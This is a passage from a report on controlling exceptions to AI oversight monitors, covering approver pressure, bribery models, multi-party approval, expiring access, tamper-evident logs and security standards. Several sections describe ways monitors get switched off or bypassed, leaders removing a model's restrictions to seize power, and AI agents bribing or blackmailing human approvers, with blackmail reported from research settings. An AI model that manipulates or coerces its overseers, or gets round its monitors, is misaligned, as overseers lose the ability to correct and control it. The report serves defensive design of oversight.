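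Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with 18 nurses, and only two were ready to give the overdose. This time the drug was familiar and the nurses could talk to colleagues as they normally would. Both samples are small and old, and attitudes to doctors may have changed between the experiments, but the difference suggests that people resist authority much better when they understand the danger and aren't deciding alone. An engineer on call on a Saturday night is in a position more like that of the 1966 nurses, who were given an unfamiliar drug and couldn't consult colleagues as usual.

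The decision to launch *Challenger* shows how a deadline can reverse an expert's refusal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stiffen the O-rings. Lawrence Mulloy and others at NASA objected strongly. Thiokol asked to discuss the matter privately, and a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended launching.

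Lund later told the presidential commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening it felt it had to prove the launch was unsafe, which it couldn't do. Pressure often works on honest people this way. Nobody asked Lund to lie, but NASA was Thiokol's main customer for the boosters. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff are expected to pause a run unless they can show that an alarm is false. This protects approvers partly because it sets the burden of proof before anyone is in a hurry.

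OpenAI's executives also cited a deadline when two employees warned them about poor monitoring. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, reports a company spokesman's reply that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them. He also accepted that the company needs to improve faster. Employees cited in the summary say that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer make most day-to-day security decisions. If so, an employee who disagrees with them has few people to appeal to.

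### The firings at OpenAI

Dismissal is the strongest pressure most companies can apply. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

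The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been a contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by critics of OpenAI.

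OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. This detail comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for firing them.

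OpenAI's position has some merit. Safety researchers have unusually broad access, and a company that never enforced its information rules against them would have exempted them from those rules. Disappearing messages also destroy the record that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks that autumn. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that the firings came after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

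But OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge. It also decided the case itself, even though some of the contacts were with people assessing its conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while doing honest safety work. Without an independent review of the evidence, it seems wrong to be confident in either account.

There is no public evidence that the three researchers had refused to approve an exception. Their case matters for approvers because others at the company have to guess what it means for them. Suppose an approver would lose $3 million in pay and shares if she were fired, and after the firings she thinks a refusal that annoys an executive carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Refusing then costs her an expected $60,000, while approving costs her nothing unless something goes wrong. Even if OpenAI fired the researchers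 entirely for good reasons, she will make the same calculation if she can't tell. The researchers say the firings have already discouraged people from speaking freely, though nobody has measured the effect.

A company could reduce this fear without giving anyone immunity. It could require someone outside the management chain, such as a board committee, to review the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who approves exceptions or deals with outside evaluators. The review would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could protect its secrets in the meantime by suspending the person's access.

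### Administrators who act on their own

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about surveillance. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that requires access to many systems other employees can't open. A House committee reported in 2016 that he had removed more than 1.5 million documents, obtained colleagues' credentials by misleading them, and searched their personal drives. Snowden and his supporters reject much of that report. Many people think he did a public service, and a US appeals court ruled that one of the programmes he revealed was illegal.

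His motives matter less for the design of oversight than the fact that one administrator could do this without anyone stopping him. The NSA responded by announcing a two-person rule for administrators, which is a form of multi-party approval. It also announced a plan to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automation. If each administrator had the 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of going rogue assumed earlier for vetted customers, that plan would cut the yearly chance of at least one rogue administrator from 9.5% to 1%.

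Carrying out these plans proved harder. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the NSA had not fully implemented the two-person rule or meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access. The NSA also lacked a reliable count of how many people had that access to begin with. Automating administrators' work also transfers their power to whoever controls the software. An AI developer that hands its administration to agents should expect the same.

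Administrators can misuse their access while believing they are protecting the system. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's city network, as an example of an insider. In 2008 he refused to give his superiors the passwords, maintaining that they weren't competent to have them. The network kept running, but the city had no administrative control of it for twelve days, and a jury later convicted him. A safety lead who distrusts her company's executives could do something similar with an AI monitor, and the company would lose control of its own oversight, even though many people might sympathise with her.

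### Leaders who could free an AI for themselves

An administrator usually has someone above him who can take his access away. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what happens when the person with too much power is the head of an AI company or a government. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has seized power in the past needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and enough of them could refuse.
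2. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do those helpers' work.
3. Developers train AI systems to refuse some orders, but whoever controls a system can have these restrictions removed or train a version without them.
4. A few leaders with such a system could therefore seize power without needing many people's consent.

They describe several ways this could happen. A leader might openly deploy AI that is loyal to him personally, insert a secret loyalty that survives when other institutions adopt the system, or keep the most powerful capabilities for himself. In this report's terms, the leader grants an exemption to his own AI, so he is both requester and approver, as at FTX. The exemption might not look unusual, because developers already run models without safeguards for testing, and staff who set up one more copy might not ask what it was for.

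Software can't occupy a capital, and the people who make up armies, courts and police forces could still refuse to cooperate. This is probably the best reason to think the danger isn't immediate, but it gets weaker as institutions hand work to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on classified American military networks, and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. Using an AI model to analyse documents is a long way from letting it command troops, but it is the kind of dependence on AI that could make human refusal less of a safeguard.

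Competition is another obstacle to a company leader who wants to use an unrestricted model to seize power. If several companies have models of similar strength, his copy faces systems that other people control. That protection fails if one developer pulls far ahead, or if a government controls all the leading developers in its country. The leader also has to hide the plan from his own engineers, which becomes easier as he needs fewer people to run the company.

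If executives need someone else's consent to remove an AI's restrictions, that someone might be a government whose leader has the same temptation. This is the hardest objection, and nobody has a fully satisfying answer to it, but requiring consent from people with different interests is better than trusting either side alone. Such a coup seems unlikely in the next few years. Even so, making sure that no chief executive can get an unrestricted model without others knowing is a basic precaution, and a very small burden compared with what it could prevent.

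### The price of an honest approver

Most corruption is about money rather than power, and the bribes can be surprisingly small. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customers' data, which was worth far more to the criminals than the agents earned in wages. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

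The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would like to hide. She can show it to the owner or conceal it, but she can't forge it. The worker will pay to keep it hidden, up to the amount he would lose if the owner saw it. In the simplest form of Tirole's result, the supervisor stays honest if her reward for reporting is at least the largest bribe the worker can deliver.

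At an AI developer, the requester is in the worker's position and the approver is in the supervisor's. Suppose a project manager will get a $200,000 bonus if a model ships on time, and an approver finds that the model failed a containment test. The manager could bribe her not to report it, but the bribe would be worth less to her than it costs him, because they must hide the payment and she may prefer cash to favours. If only 40% of the value reaches her, the most he can offer is worth $80,000 to her, so the company must pay her at least that much for reporting the failure. If she finds five such failures a year, that comes to $400,000.

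A later audit reduces the reward needed to keep an approver honest. She stays honest if her reward is at least *B* − *pL*, where *B* is the largest bribe that can be delivered, *p* is the chance that an audit exposes a concealed failure, and *L* is what she loses if it does.

| Situation | Largest deliverable bribe | Expected loss if she conceals | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 bonus, no audit | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
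| $200,000 bonus, 10% chance of losing $500,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| $50,000 bonus, same audit | $20,000 | $50,000 | None |
| A foreign government pays $20 million, same audit | $20 million | $50,000 | $19.95 million |

The cheapest solution is often to reduce what the requester has to gain. In the third row, the company made the approver honest by changing the project manager's bonus rather than the approver's pay. Rewards stop working in the last row, because no company will pay an approver $20 million each time she reports an offer. In that case, the company has to make sure that no one person can deliver what the briber wants.

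The same calculation applies to pressure. If an approver expects a report to cost her $60,000 because it may get her fired, her reward for reporting is minus $60,000. Under the audit in the table, concealing the failure costs her an expected $50,000, so she conceals it even if nobody offers a bribe. A company that punishes bad news may therefore give approvers the same incentive to conceal failures as a bribe would.

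The model leaves out motives other than rewards. Many approvers would be honest without them, and Snowden and Childs weren't acting for money. An approver can also find something wrong with almost any request, even if she can't forge a test result, so she would refuse too many if the company paid her for every refusal. It would be safer to pay only for failures that a second person confirms, and to treat her no worse when an honest warning turns out to be mistaken.

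### What an AI could offer

An AI agent doesn't usually have money of its own, but it can bribe an approver with work. It could finish her overdue report, improve the results on which her promotion depends, or give her projects priority on shared computers. It could also promise her something later, though this is a weak offer. Tirole assumes that people who collude keep their promises, but an approver has little reason to expect that from a model that the company may replace in a few months.

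An approver is most likely to benefit from an exemption through her ordinary work, without any secret deal. Suppose the monitor keeps holding up an agent that works for her team, and an exemption would save her five hours a week. At $100 an hour, that is worth $26,000 a year to the team. The agent only has to make a truthful request, and the company may even praise her for the extra output. Nobody would call this a bribe, but it affects her decision in the same way, so approvers shouldn't rule on exemptions for agents whose work they depend on.

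An agent can also offer favours to several approvers more cheaply than a human can. A human with $80,000 to spend on bribes can offer it all to one approver or $20,000 each to four. An agent that offers to do paperwork can make the same offer to all four at once for little more than the price of computing time. Adding approvers therefore raises the cost of bribery less when the requester is an AI than when it is a person.

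An agent could also threaten an approver. Pistillo and colleagues note that models have resorted to blackmail, though only in research settings. An agent that reads the company's email may find something that an approver wants to hide. Access to private messages is therefore a reason to be more careful about an agent's requests, even if the agent has never misused that access. An approver who is threatened needs to be able to report it without the company punishing her for the secret.

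When the approver is an AI model, a bonus has no effect and the threat of retraining may not deter it. If the requester is a copy of the same model, it may not need to offer anything for approval, because both copies could make the same mistake about what is acceptable. Rewards can't fix a shared mistake, so the company would need a reviewer that doesn't share the requester's training, such as a different developer's model or a person.

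## Dividing, limiting and recording the power to grant exceptions

A company can rarely tell in advance which approver will fall for an impostor or take a bribe, but it can limit the harm that approver can do. It can require several people's consent, make exceptions expire, keep a record that approvers can't change, or build systems in which nobody can grant exceptions. Each of these measures takes time or reduces flexibility, so it makes little sense to apply all of them to every request.

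### Requiring a second person

The best-known form of multi-party approval protects nuclear weapons. Two officers staff each launch control centre for America's land-based missiles. The codes that prove an order is genuine are in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. To launch, the officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another centre must do the same. A second officer who simply turned a key when asked would add almost no protection. The Air Force also requires each officer to understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

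The two-person rule does not apply to the person who gives the order. A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Advisers may object, and officers may refuse a plainly illegal order, but the officers' main job is to confirm that the order came from the president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The two-person rule stops an officer from launching without an order, but careful officers will still carry out a bad order as reliably as a good one.

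The usual argument for giving the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike is speed, because a Russian missile could arrive within about 30 minutes. That argument is much weaker when the United States would be striking first. For such cases, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense certify the order as genuine and the attorney general certify it as legal. Most exceptions to AI oversight can also wait an hour for a second opinion with little harm. A company that requires a second signature from engineers but lets its chief executive turn off a monitor with a phone call has copied the weakest part of the nuclear system, the president's power to act alone.

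Security standards call approval by two people "dual authorisation". In NIST's version, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces, two authorised people must approve a sensitive command before it runs. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, which makes collusion harder. If six people share the duty and software picks two at random for each request, someone who has bribed two of them has a 1 in 15 chance that both will be picked. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response.

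*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, explains how requiring a second person's approval helps. The approver may catch an honest mistake, and a dishonest employee has to risk involving someone else. An outside attacker has to compromise two people or get a carefully disguised change past the approver. The main drawback is that people have to wait for approval.

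The protection also depends on how specific the request is. An approver knows what a colleague will do if he asks to suspend blocking for agent 12 until 09:00 on Monday, but not if he asks to act as an administrator for an hour. A company therefore needs to build small, specific commands before its approvals offer much protection. For emergencies that no existing command covers, Google's engineers suggest making the administrator work through a restricted machine, where a colleague may have to approve each command.

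Google's engineers also warn that requiring approval has little value unless approvers can refuse. An engineer may not feel able to turn down a manager or someone standing over her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals. Both work well for reversible actions, but for irreversible ones the referral has to come before the action.

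### How many approvers to require

Suppose an adversary makes an improper request and has a 5% chance of having compromised each approver, by deceiving her, bribing her or stealing her account. Suppose also that each approver has a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and that all these chances are independent. If the rule requires *k* of *n* approvers, the improper request is approved only if at least *k* are compromised, and an urgent request fails if fewer than *k* are reachable.

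When two of three approvers must agree, the chance of a wrongful approval is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The chance that at least two of the three are unreachable is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that one superior sways all the approvers at once.

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Failure in an emergency | Wrongful approval, with the superior |
|---|---|---|---|
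| One approver | 5% | 20% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If approvers are compromised or away independently of one another, requiring 3 of 5 to agree is safer and more reliable than relying on one, because an adversary is unlikely to have compromised three people and three are unlikely to be away at once. But the company must train five approvers and use three people's time on each request. Requiring 2 of 2 fails in more than a third of emergencies because at least one approver is away. Missile crews avoid that problem by keeping both officers on duty together underground, which few AI companies would want to do.

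The number of people who can approve an exception matters as much as the number who must approve it. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend that two administrators approve sensitive actions, partly so that an attacker who takes over one administrator's account can't lock out the rest. But if any two of ten administrators can approve, an adversary who knows which two he has compromised will ask them. If each administrator independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of the ten are compromised is 8.6%, which is worse than the 5% risk of relying on one named approver. If software assigns two of the ten at random and the requester can't ask for others, the chance that both are compromised falls to 0.25%.

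A company also has to decide whether the requester counts as one of the two people. If the requester counts and is the adversary, only one other person can stop him, and the chance of a wrongful approval returns to 5%. Two-person rules of this kind protect well against a stolen account but less well against a dishonest employee.

Approvers may also become less careful if they know that others will check the same request. If this raises each person's chance of wrongly approving from 5% to 15%, the 2 of 3 rule would let through 6.1% of improper requests, compared with 5% for a single careful approver. A 3 of 5 rule would let through 2.7%. To discourage this carelessness, the software can hide the other approvers' decisions until each person has recorded their own decision and the reason for it.

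Finally, an administrator who can add two friends to the list of approvers can get around the rule without persuading anyone already on the list. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many signatures as the most dangerous exception that people on it can approve.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

The last column of the table, which includes a superior who might sway all the approvers, is probably the closest to real life. He accounts for about 95% of the remaining risk when three of five approvers must agree. Adding four more approvers reduces the total risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%, but halving the chance that he can sway everyone reduces it to 1.1%. A company with five approvers should therefore work next on making them independent rather than on hiring a sixth.

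The simplest way to keep approvers independent of each other is to choose people who report to different managers. In most companies those managers all report to the same chief executive, so for the most serious exceptions at least one approver should be someone the chief executive can't easily dismiss, such as a board member. Approvers should also get the request separately, because in a meeting the first senior person to speak may decide the matter for everyone.

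Approvers may also depend on the same equipment. Barrett and colleagues point out that the "multiple parties" in a large company often use identical, centrally managed computers, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several. For very risky operations, they describe a further check in which the requester must confirm the action on a specially secured phone. This helps if many computers are compromised, but it doesn't stop a dishonest requester, who will confirm his own request. They therefore recommend combining it with approval by a second person.

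AI approvers can be even less independent of one another than people are. If one model wrongly approves 5% of improper requests, five copies of it will probably approve mostly the same ones, so requiring approvals from three of the five still lets through about 5%. A software reviewer may help more as an addition to human approvers, because nobody can threaten to fire it. It won't necessarily catch what they miss, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggested, but an executive who wants its approval has to change its settings, which leaves a record.

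Emergencies can also make several approvers unreachable at once. If there is a 5% chance that an outage takes down the approval system, the failure rate for a rule requiring 3 of 5 approvers rises from 5.8% to 10.5%. A second way to reach people, such as a printed phone list, would help more than adding two approvers who use the same system.

### Access that expires by itself

Many administrators have standing access, which means their accounts can always do everything their job might require. The alternative is to give each account few permissions and add more on request for a limited time.

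Suppose a company has 30 administrators, and each needs high-level access for 40 hours a year. With standing access, their accounts have that access for 30 × 8,760 = 262,800 hours a year. If they instead request access only for the hours they need, the total is 1,200 hours, a reduction of more than 99%. Someone who steals an administrator's password at a random moment will then usually get an account that can't do much. The thief can still request access, but if a second person has to approve the request, the thief must deceive that person too.

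Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system like this for model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This timing matters because someone who approved access months in advance couldn't have known what a later request would be for.

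To make an exception expire, the system can store an end time and check it before every action. This lets the company cancel access immediately, but all work stops if the checking service fails. Alternatively, the system can issue a credential with its own end time, which works without constant checks but may stay valid after someone cancels the permission. A reasonable compromise is to issue credentials that last an hour and renew them automatically for as long as the permission stands. After a cancellation, the requester keeps access for half an hour on average and an hour at most. Anthropic requires a new login to its privileged cloud accounts every hour, which similarly limits how long a stolen credential is useful.

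Expiring access annoys people, especially when it ends during a repair, so some will ask for more time than they need. The software can reduce this by making short extensions easy and showing approvers how long similar jobs took. Google's engineers note that the company can also use a record of temporary access to find common requests and build a safer command for them.

The power to approve can also expire. If three of ten trained approvers are on duty each week and only they can approve requests, a 2 of 3 rule carries the 0.7% risk from the table rather than the 8.6% risk of letting any two of the ten decide. While an approver is on holiday, neither she nor anyone who has stolen her account can grant an exception.

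A time limit doesn't limit how much an agent does before the time runs out. An agent allowed to read 100 customer records at a time can copy a whole database in an afternoon, even though each step looks harmless. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising AI agents. In simple cases, a company can set a total, such as 500 records or 20 terabytes of storage, and end the exception when the agent reaches it. Setting a total is much harder when the harm comes from combining different actions, because the combination may be one that nobody foresaw.

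### Records that approvers can't alter

An approver who can edit the audit log can approve something improper and then delete the evidence. Hash chaining makes such a deletion visible. Each entry gets a code that depends on the entry and the previous code, so changing one entry affects all the codes that follow. If *e*ᵢ is an entry, *c*ᵢ its code and *H* the function that calculates codes, then *c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

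In a toy version, the software turns each entry into a number, multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts with a code of 1.

| Log entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off for agent 12 | 204 | 7 × 1 + 204 = 211 | 211 |
| Monitor off for agent 31 | 518 | 7 × 211 + 518 = 1,995 | 995 |
| Agent 12 stopped | 377 | 7 × 995 + 377 = 7,342 | 342 |
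| Monitor on for agent 12 | 640 | 7 × 342 + 640 = 3,034 | 034 |

If an approver deletes the entry about agent 31, the entry about stopping agent 12 will come straight after code 211. Its code should then be 854, the last three digits of 7 × 211 + 377 = 1,854. The log has 342, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch.

A more careful approver could also recalculate the later codes. The last two would become 854 and 618, and the log would look consistent again. But anyone outside her control who had written down the original final code, 034, could tell that the history had changed. So the latest code has to go regularly to someone else, such as an outside auditor. In 1995 the company Surety began printing codes of this kind in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where nobody could quietly change them.

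With the toy version, a forger could quickly find a false entry that restores 034. A real system uses a function such as SHA-256, whose output is a 256-bit number, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do the same with it.

Hash chaining still leaves several gaps. It reveals that someone deleted an entry but can't recover it, so the company needs a copy elsewhere. If the latest code goes to the auditor once an hour, an approver can rewrite any entry made since the last code was sent without being detected. Hash chaining also can't reveal that an entry was never made. The command that turns off a monitor should therefore write its log entry first and not run if that fails.

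Entries also need enough detail to be useful. Google's engineers point out that a record that someone opened a general administrator session shows little about what they did in it, and that a skilled insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions. Specific commands produce much clearer entries than general sessions do. Google also links entries to a structured reason, such as a ticket number, so software can check whether the ticket exists and concerns the right customer.

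Someone has to read the log, and who should read it depends on what the company is looking for. At Google, teams usually review their own members' emergency access, because a teammate can tell when someone keeps opening a system they don't need. A central group looks for outside attackers, whose actions may seem minor to each affected team. Teammates may be friends, so I would add a central check on any logged action that weakens a monitor.

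### Systems that nobody can open

The most drastic design removes privileged access altogether. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding to run on a phone. Apple wanted to process personal data on its servers without letting even its own administrators see it.

The servers have no remote login that staff could use to look around, even during a serious outage. They don't keep a user's data after answering the request, and only the kinds of log entry and measurement that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. Apple lists the software for these servers in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly change. A phone sends data only after the server proves cryptographically that it is running software listed in that log. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

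This restriction makes servers much harder for operators to maintain. If a server fails on one user's request, an engineer can't open the machine or read the request to find out why. She has to rely on the measurements Apple decided in advance to include, and often the only fix is a new version of the software. A small company that changes its product every week would find this very hard.

An AI developer would also lose some oversight, because if nobody can read what users ask, nobody can later search the requests for signs of a weapons project or a stolen account. Anthropic, by contrast, is keeping data for longer on its most capable models. It seems better to apply Apple's idea to the monitor than to users' conversations. A developer could build an agent to start only if the monitor proved that it was running an approved version with blocking turned on. Staff could still read the records,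 but nobody could secretly switch the monitor off.

This design moves the power to make exceptions to whoever can release new software, since a new version could include a way in. That is still an improvement, because releases are less frequent than administrator logins and easier to inspect. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a related control on Google's own servers, where code must meet certain standards and go through a change process before it can access user data. This makes it harder for an employee acting alone, or someone who has stolen an employee's account, to reach the data by writing a program.

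If nobody can switch off a monitor and agents halt whenever it fails, a failure stops all work until a new version is ready. A developer should probably lock its monitor this way only for its most dangerous systems, and only after the monitor has worked reliably for some time.

### What security standards require for AI developers

Most published security standards for AI developers concern model weights, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without any safeguards. The research organisation RAND (2024) set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it.

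| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Selected rules on insiders and records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | Insiders not covered; logs that people can add to but not edit |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Multi-party approval for sensitive access; an insider threat programme |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected by hardware; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
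| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; no way to recover a lost key |

The last rule is an extreme example of refusing exceptions. An attacker could also use any method of recovering a lost key, so at Level 5 the company accepts that losing the key may mean losing the data.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some thought the number had to be in the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests easing the conflict by giving most staff a restricted program that lets them use the weights but not copy them. A company could similarly let many engineers adjust a monitor within fixed limits but allow very few to turn it off.

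AI developers started well below the top of this scale. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were between Levels 2 and 3. If that was right, many still lacked some of the protections against insiders that begin at Level 3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, companies will probably reach automated AI research before Level 5. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged that no leading developer, including Anthropic, yet met the standard for stopping sophisticated state attackers.

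In the task force's draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues take the two-person idea further. They would require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that hold the most sensitive systems, and at least one person with the highest clearance to take part in approving any operation on the weights. They acknowledge that private companies can't vet people as governments can, and treat dual authorisation as partly a substitute. That may not be enough, and they leave open whether governments will have to help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme that would include work on personnel security.

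The draft standard counts a misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include measures designed for one. For instance, requiring two people to be present in a room does little to restrain an AI agent already running on the machines there. The standard is therefore more useful for restraining the humans who approve exceptions than the AIs that request them.

These methods also protect knowledge less well than they protect model weights. According to a later RAND report, a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but ideas for better algorithms spread through code, documents and conversations. Knowledge of which agents a monitor skips spreads in the same way, and engineers who have it keep it regardless of the approval rules.

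### What Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic has described one of the clearest two-party controls of any AI developer, but its ASL-3 security standard doesn't claim to stop the people most likely to use that control. The standard covers "basic" insiders and excludes "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has no lasting access and can't request temporary access.

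Every employee who can use the two-party system to request access to those systems is therefore a sophisticated insider, whom the standard doesn't cover. The two-party control still applies to these employees, and probably deters or stops some who would steal the weights. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would be enough against them. Someone who reads only that Anthropic protects weights against insiders could easily think it does.

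Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In 2025 it argued that models at this level didn't need protection against these insiders. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The newer explanation is more candid and suggests that the exclusion is based on what the company can do rather than on how much protection its models need.

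The August 2026 report keeps these exclusions. It lists ten security controls, including two-party approval, but according to ai.rud.is the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether two-party approval has a significant weakness. An independent reviewer should see the caveats, even though there are good reasons to hide them from attackers.

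OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, with permissions that can expire and multi-party approval for access to storage that holds model weights. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in setting its security goals. All these descriptions focus on who can copy a model rather than who can exempt one from oversight. Anthropic's control also covers "other sensitive resources", but the company doesn't list its monitors' settings among them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that there are simple ways to disable its internal monitoring.

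This may be the easiest gap for developers to close, since they already have the approval software. Google's example scheme for classifying access rates the power to bypass normal controls, including by reducing logging, as high risk even on systems whose data anyone in the company may read. By the same reasoning, turning off a monitor should need strict approval even if the agent it watches is doing routine work. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which suggests that it saw part of this problem early.

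### A procedure for the weekend request

The engineer's weekend request needs less protection than a missile silo. To estimate how much, suppose that one request in 200 is improper and that each extra approver costs $25 of working time. Requiring approval from 2 of 3 people instead of one person prevents one wrongful approval in about 4,700 requests, at a cost of about $117,000. Moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 prevents one more in about 33,000 requests, at a cost of about $820,000. Each change is worthwhile if a wrongful exception could do more damage than it costs to prevent one. That is unlikely for an agent confined to scratch files but very likely for one that can reach customers' data.

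A company could therefore sort requests by the harm they might do:

| Possible harm | Example | Consent required | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester has to redo her own work | The agent can write only to scratch files | One approver from outside her project | One weekend |
| Colleagues lose work that backups can restore | The agent can change a shared server | 2 of 3 | 12 hours |
| Customers or outsiders suffer | The agent can reach customer data or the internet | 3 of 5, from at least three reporting lines | 4 hours, with a person watching |
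| Severe harm that nobody can undo | Exporting weights, or turning off the monitor for every agent | 4 of 5, including a board member | One named action |

Requiring approval from 4 of 5 people fails about 26% of the time at short notice, but actions this dangerous can usually wait until morning. In a real attack, defenders would still have the narrow emergency access the company had already prepared.

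The engineer's request would go through these steps:

1. On Friday afternoon she enters the agent's name, the reason, and the start and end times in the company's register of exemptions. She asks to suspend only the blocking, so the flags, transcripts and offline monitor stay on.
2. The software looks up what the agent can actually reach and assigns the level of harm. If she chose the level herself, she would be tempted to pick the lowest.
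3. The software picks an approver from that week's rota who doesn't depend on the agent's work. The approver sees the consequences in plain words, confirms on a separate device and records a reason.
4. A single command suspends the blocking for this agent until 09:00 on Monday. Nobody logs in as an administrator. The command writes to a chained log that another team holds, and the latest code goes to an outside auditor.
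5. The exception ends early if the agent uses more than a set amount of storage, starts a helper or gains access to anything new.
6. On Monday the blocking comes back on by itself. Someone who had no part in the approval compares the log with the live settings and reads a sample of what the agent did.

If the software finds on Friday that the agent can also change a shared server, the request moves up a level. The engineer can then find a second approver and accept a 12-hour limit, or remove the agent's access to the server. Removing access is probably quicker, and it makes the agent safer. A good procedure should often have this effect, because it gives people a reason to ask for less.

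She might also try to split a large exception into several small ones that each fall in the lowest row. The software should therefore add up all the exceptions the same person or project has in force and assign the level from the total.

Suppose an executive phones the on-call engineer on Saturday and tells her to let a second agent run unmonitored. She has no command to do that. She can only open a new request, which the software will send to approvers who don't report to him. He may still pressure them, but he has to do it openly and to people he didn't choose. The log will also list him as the source of the request.

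Stopping the agent should be much simpler. Anyone on call can end the task and withdraw the agent's credentials without first giving a reason. If five people have this power and each is independently unreachable 20% of the time, the chance that nobody can stop the agent is about 0.03%. Restarting the agent without the blocking monitor requires a new approval at the level that now applies, and the approver sees why the agent stopped.

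None of this should take much of the approvers' time. Suppose the company gets 20 requests a month, of which 15 need one approver, four need two and one needs three. That makes 26 approvals, or six and a half hours a month at 15 minutes each. Building the software is more work, so a small developer may have to start with a shared form and two people who are actually allowed to refuse requests.

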